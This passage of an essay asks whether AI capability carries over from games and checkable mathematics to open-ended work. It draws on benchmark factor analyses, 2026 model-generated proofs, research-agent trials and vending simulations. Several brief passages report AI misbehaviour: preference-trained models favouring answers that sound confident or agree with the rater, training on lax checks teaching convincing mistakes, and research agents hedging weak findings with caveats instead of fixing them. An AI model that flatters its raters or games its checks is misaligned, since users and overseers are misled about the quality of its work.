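These are averages over many people, and predicting what one particular colleague will find impressive is a different task. A sceptic could also object that a model trained on human writing has borrowed a human point of view, so its success shows nothing about a truly alien mind. That may be so, but it would mean that a mind without a human brain can acquire a human point of view by reading. Even if a mind must resemble people to understand them, that would then be no reason to think a mind without a human brain can't do so.

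## Whether AI skill carries over from games to other work

GPT-4 learned to predict text, but it could also predict the results of survey experiments. Researchers can test how far one skill carries over to others more easily in AI systems than in people. They can't raise a person's intelligence while keeping that person's health, parents and friends the same. But when a company replaces an AI model with a better one, anyone can give both models the same task under the same conditions and compare the results.

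Engines that beat grandmasters can't apply their skill to other work. DeepMind trained separate AlphaZero networks for chess and Go, and neither could play the other's game or write a letter. Language models, by contrast, can at least attempt almost any task that people can put into words. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a post by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, contrasts early language models with AlphaGo, the Go program that came before AlphaZero. The early language models learned only to predict the next word of fairly unselected web pages, but they soon overtook programs that specialists had built for particular language tasks.

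### A general factor in machines

Researchers measure how strongly language models' skills are correlated with the same method psychologists use to find *g*. They make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks). They rescale the columns so that every benchmark has the same average and spread, then find the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models.

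If every pair of benchmarks had the same correlation $c$, this sum would account for the following share of the variation among $K$ benchmarks:

$$\text{share} = \frac{1 + (K-1)\,c}{K}$$

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, compared 96 versions of recent models on 12 benchmarks and found an average correlation of 0.79 between the benchmarks. A single factor explained 79 per cent of the variation in scores. That share would be 8 per cent if the benchmarks were unrelated and 81 per cent if every pair had a correlation of 0.79.

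Other recent analyses also found one dominant factor. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that it accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in scores among 19 models on five benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 per cent for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70 per cent. Epoch AI found about half in a larger collection, after estimating many missing scores. Krakauer says the figure for people is typically 40 to 60 per cent.

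The higher figures don't mean that machines have a more general intelligence than people. If a teacher tested children aged five to fifteen on reading and running, the scores would be closely correlated because older children do better at both, even if the two skills had nothing else in common. Correlations between language models' scores have a similar problem because, as Epoch AI points out, models released years apart differ on almost any task.

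Researchers can allow for this by comparing each model with others of its age. When Krakauer did so, the share fell from 90 to 77 per cent, and all the correlations remained positive. Zhu used a slightly different measure and found a drop from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, although with so few models the true change could be anything from a small rise to a fall of 33 points. Newer models really are better, so this adjustment also removes some real differences in ability.

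Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor often just reflects a model's size, meaning how many adjustable connections it has. This is a problem for measuring separate abilities, such as mathematical reasoning, but it matters less for the question of whether intelligence is widely useful. If enlarging a model makes it better at law, physics and programming at once, whatever the enlargement adds is useful in all three.

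Shared training data are harder to dismiss as an explanation. Different companies train their models on much of the same web text and prepare them for the same well-known benchmarks. A model could then improve at both law and chemistry because its developers had bought more material on each, even if learning one didn't help with the other. Epoch AI calls this the contingent explanation. The deep explanation is that a single ability underlies performance on tasks that look unrelated, and benchmark scores would look much the same under either explanation.

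Epoch AI's data contain a little evidence for the contingent explanation. Beyond the general factor, the data showed a second, much weaker pattern that separated models that were good at using computers from models that were good at vision and advanced mathematics. The models at the computer-using end were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents. If one ability governed everything, that focus should have made Claude just as good at mathematics.

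Paid work doesn't seem to need a separate ability, at least as benchmarks measure it. Four of Zhu's 12 benchmarks imitate professional or office tasks, and they did not form a separate factor. A model's average on the other 11 benchmarks accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in its score on one of these four. Three of those 11 were also work benchmarks, so this only partly tests whether academic skill carries over to work.

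All these benchmarks also consist of tasks that can be done on a computer. Goldfeder and colleagues cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that chess is easy for computers and walking is hard, while the reverse is true for people. A general factor among written tests is not evidence of how well a robot could mend a pipe.

The general factor is compatible with strange failures by the best models, because correlations show only whether the models that do best on one test also do best on another. If every model lost 50 points on a test because of a shared weakness, the correlations would stay the same. The statistics can therefore be right even though the Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* seems to contradict them when it says that one skill often predicts similar skills in people, but not in AI. In one test, models had to work out how many kiwis Oliver had picked over three days. They did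 worse when the question mentioned that five of the kiwis were rather small, which makes no difference to the answer. A buyer can't assume that a model that wins medals at mathematics will get simple arithmetic questions like this right.

### The proofs of 2026

The strongest results outside games are in mathematics. Patel (2026) writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that language models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, could barely solve school competition problems in 2024, and won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In autumn 2026, a model took 88 hours to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each.

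On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Suppose a host wants to divide guests between two rooms to separate as many quarrelling pairs as possible. No known fast method always finds the best division, but one always separates at least 87.8 per cent as many pairs as the best division would. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as thousands of other problems for which nobody has a fast method.

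The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. In messages quoted by her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, she called the main construction in OpenAI's paper new and bizarre, and said the paper was so badly written that she could read it only with AI help. Aaronson (2026) added in *The Mathocalypse* that hardly anyone had understood any of the new proofs yet. Mathematicians could still rely on this one because it came with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

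In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, says the Lean version of the proof is 17.4 million lines long.

Three days after Aaronson's post, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For the table with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. For a 20-by-20 table, each formula has about 2.4 billion billion products to add or subtract. A shortcut computes the determinant in a few thousand steps, and the conjecture was that the permanent has no comparable shortcut.

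Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, compares the two results. Anthropic's models proved that for a table with $n$ rows, the number of additions and multiplications must grow at least as fast as

$$e^{\,k(\log n)^{4/3}}$$

for some constant $k$. OpenAI's result has 5/4 in place of 4/3 and is slightly weaker. A shortcut like the one for the determinant would need only about $n^p$ steps for some fixed power $p$, which is the same as $e^{\,p \log n}$. As $n$ grows, $(\log n)^{4/3}$ eventually outgrows any fixed multiple of $\log n$, so no such shortcut exists.

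A day later OpenAI settled how fast two large tables of numbers can be multiplied, the problem on which AlphaEvolve had saved a single multiplication in a special case. With the method taught at school, doubling the number of rows and columns multiplies the work by eight. A method from 1969 reduces this to seven. Aaronson (2026) explains in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that under the best possible method, the work for tables with $n$ rows and columns grows as $n^{9/4}$, so doubling their size multiplies the work by about 4.8. OpenAI had found a method that good in October and now proved that nobody can improve on the exponent. Aaronson had often heard colleagues say with great confidence that the exponent would be 2, so experts had overestimated the room for improvement.

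Proving a theorem doesn't require beating an opponent, so these proofs are evidence against the claim that intelligence helps mainly in contests, as well as the claim that it is useless. They don't show that thinking is valuable in everyday life, because the permanent of a matrix matters little to most people.

### Why mathematics resembles chess

A sceptic could reply that mathematics and computer programming are much like games, because the rules are exact, a failed attempt does no harm, and a computer can easily check the result. The proof checker Lean can determine whether a proof is valid, much as a chess program can determine whether a position is checkmate.

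An easy check helps in two ways. First, it lets a model find a rare success by making many attempts. If one attempt in 1,000 proves a theorem, 1,000 independent attempts have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one proof, and Lean will identify it. In the pump model, this is like having an $r$ of 1. Second, the check helps with training. Developers give a model thousands of problems, let it attempt each one many times, and adjust its connections to make the successful attempts more likely. For programs, automatic tests take the place of Lean. The improved model can then solve harder problems, which provide more successes to learn from. A long proof also consists of many small steps that Lean can check separately, so the search resembles opening the lock that clicks for each correct digit.

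Now suppose that a human expert has to judge the attempts and wrongly accepts one bad proof in 100. On average, 1,000 attempts will include one good proof and ten bad ones that the expert accepts. Training the model on these proofs would mostly teach it to write convincing mistakes.

Companies face this problem whenever they train a model to give advice or write essays. According to an essay in The Yale Review, they pay people to choose the best of several answers and train the model on those choices. But people may choose an answer because it sounds confident or agrees with them. The same essay describes an image-recognition program that also relied on a misleading cue. It was good at telling dangerous skin lesions from harmless ones, partly because doctors had more often placed a ruler beside the dangerous ones.

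The reply is a good explanation of why mathematics came first, but it changes the sceptic's claim. The original exceptions were trivial problems such as chess and Go. If the exceptions now include mathematics, software and everything else where answers are easy to check, they cover a large and growing part of science and industry. The sceptic could then say only that intelligence is of little use where answers are hard to check.

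### Work without a cheap check

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on research questions whose answers no program can score. They found two good papers that human researchers had submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet published. They gave an agent the main question of each paper, six days, $3,000 of access to Claude Opus 4.8, computing power for experiments and full use of the internet. The original researchers then reviewed the agent's papers.

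The agents did all the programming without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of their budget for the model. A rerun of one question with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed nearly all the same faults.

The agents struggled even though they could get feedback on their work. They submitted their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and their own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats to weak findings when they should have tried something else. The evidence is limited, because there were only two papers and the human reviewers knew an AI had written them. Those reviewers had also spent months on the same questions and may have preferred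 their own approach.

Models have done better at professional tasks with clear instructions. For GDPval, OpenAI asked experienced workers in 44 occupations to write tasks from their own jobs, such as preparing a legal brief or a nursing plan. Other experts then compared a model's work with a professional's, without knowing which was which. In September 2025 the best model equalled or beat the professional in 48 per cent of comparisons. In December 2025 GPT-5.2 did so in 71 per cent. These tasks have no automatic check either, so automatic checking alone can't easily explain the rapid improvement.

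The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on whole freelance projects, such as animated videos and architectural plans, that took people about 29 hours on average. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result. In October 2025 the best AI agent succeeded in only 2.5 per cent of 240 projects. The projects are longer than GDPval's tasks and involve many kinds of files, so an agent has more chances to make a mistake that ruins the whole project.

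Running a business takes even longer. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a year. It has to find suppliers, bargain, set prices and remember what it has ordered. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished with an average of $574, and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, with $5,478. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would earn about $63,000.

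In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs also let Claude run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The first version, in 2025, lost money, partly because it sold metal cubes below cost and let employees talk it into discounts. Later that year, newer models with better tools and stricter procedures mostly made a profit, although staff could still talk them into bad deals. Because the tools and models changed together, the experiment can't show how much of the profit came from better thinking.

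ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games released in March 2026, shows that models can do badly even at games when they have had no chance to practise. Players get no instructions and must work out both the rules and the aim. People could solve all the games, while the best models at the time scored below 1 per cent. The scoring is severe. It squares the ratio of a person's number of moves to the model's, so a model that solved every game but took ten times as many moves as a person would score only 1 per cent. Still, a computer can check success in these games perfectly, and that didn't help the models much without practice.

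### A growing gap or a preview

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) conclude that there is a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think forecasts of runaway progress rely too much on tests with an automatic score. Researchers have to decide which hypotheses are worth testing and when to abandon an approach, and these decisions have no such score.

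Patel draws the opposite lesson from the same year. He used to think it would take most of a decade for machines to outdo people at everything. After watching the advance in mathematics, he now expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's point that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful mathematical questions or open up new fields, but replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. He also thinks this weakness matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians value a proof largely for the ideas it leads to, whereas an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new method trains better models, which it can measure. Much of AI research also consists of persistent trial and error and connecting ideas from neighbouring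 fields, and the models already excel at both.

Patel supports this with figures from the companies. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. METR, an independent organisation that spent three months inside Anthropic, concluded that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year before, mostly because of AI. But these tasks are well defined, so the figures don't show that AI can choose a direction for research.

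The gap can also grow while both kinds of skill improve. If scores rise from 20 to 90 on verifiable tasks and from 10 to 30 on open-ended ones, the gap grows from 10 points to 60, although the open-ended score has tripled. The results from GDPval and Vending-Bench fit this pattern better than they fit a lack of progress on open-ended tasks. Kapoor and colleagues have measured open-ended research only once, so they don't yet know whether AI is getting better at it. They plan to repeat the tests with newer models, and if Patel is right, the reviewers should soon start accepting some of the papers.

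Even if AI never does as well at other work as it does at games, that would not by itself show that intelligence is mainly useful for games. A machine can do badly at a task because it lacks the necessary ability, as a child would at surgery, or because ability makes little difference to the result, as in roulette. Only the second reason would show that intelligence is of little use for the task.

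Most of these failures are of the first kind. The human researchers wrote good papers on the questions the agents failed on, although the researchers had months and the agents had six days. Freelancers had already completed every project in the Remote Labor Index. In Vending-Bench 2, Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor both started with $500, and Gemini 3 Pro finished the year with more than nine times as much money as its predecessor did.

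These tests leave out much of what the sceptic had in mind. The simulated customers of a vending machine buy at once if the price is acceptable, but a hospital may take years to adopt a treatment that works. Kapoor and colleagues think such delays will limit the pace of change more than AI's abilities will, but they also ask how the delays could be shortened. If clinical trials hold up new medicines, for example, they want to know what prevents researchers from doing more testing in computer simulations, and how regulators could change their procedures.
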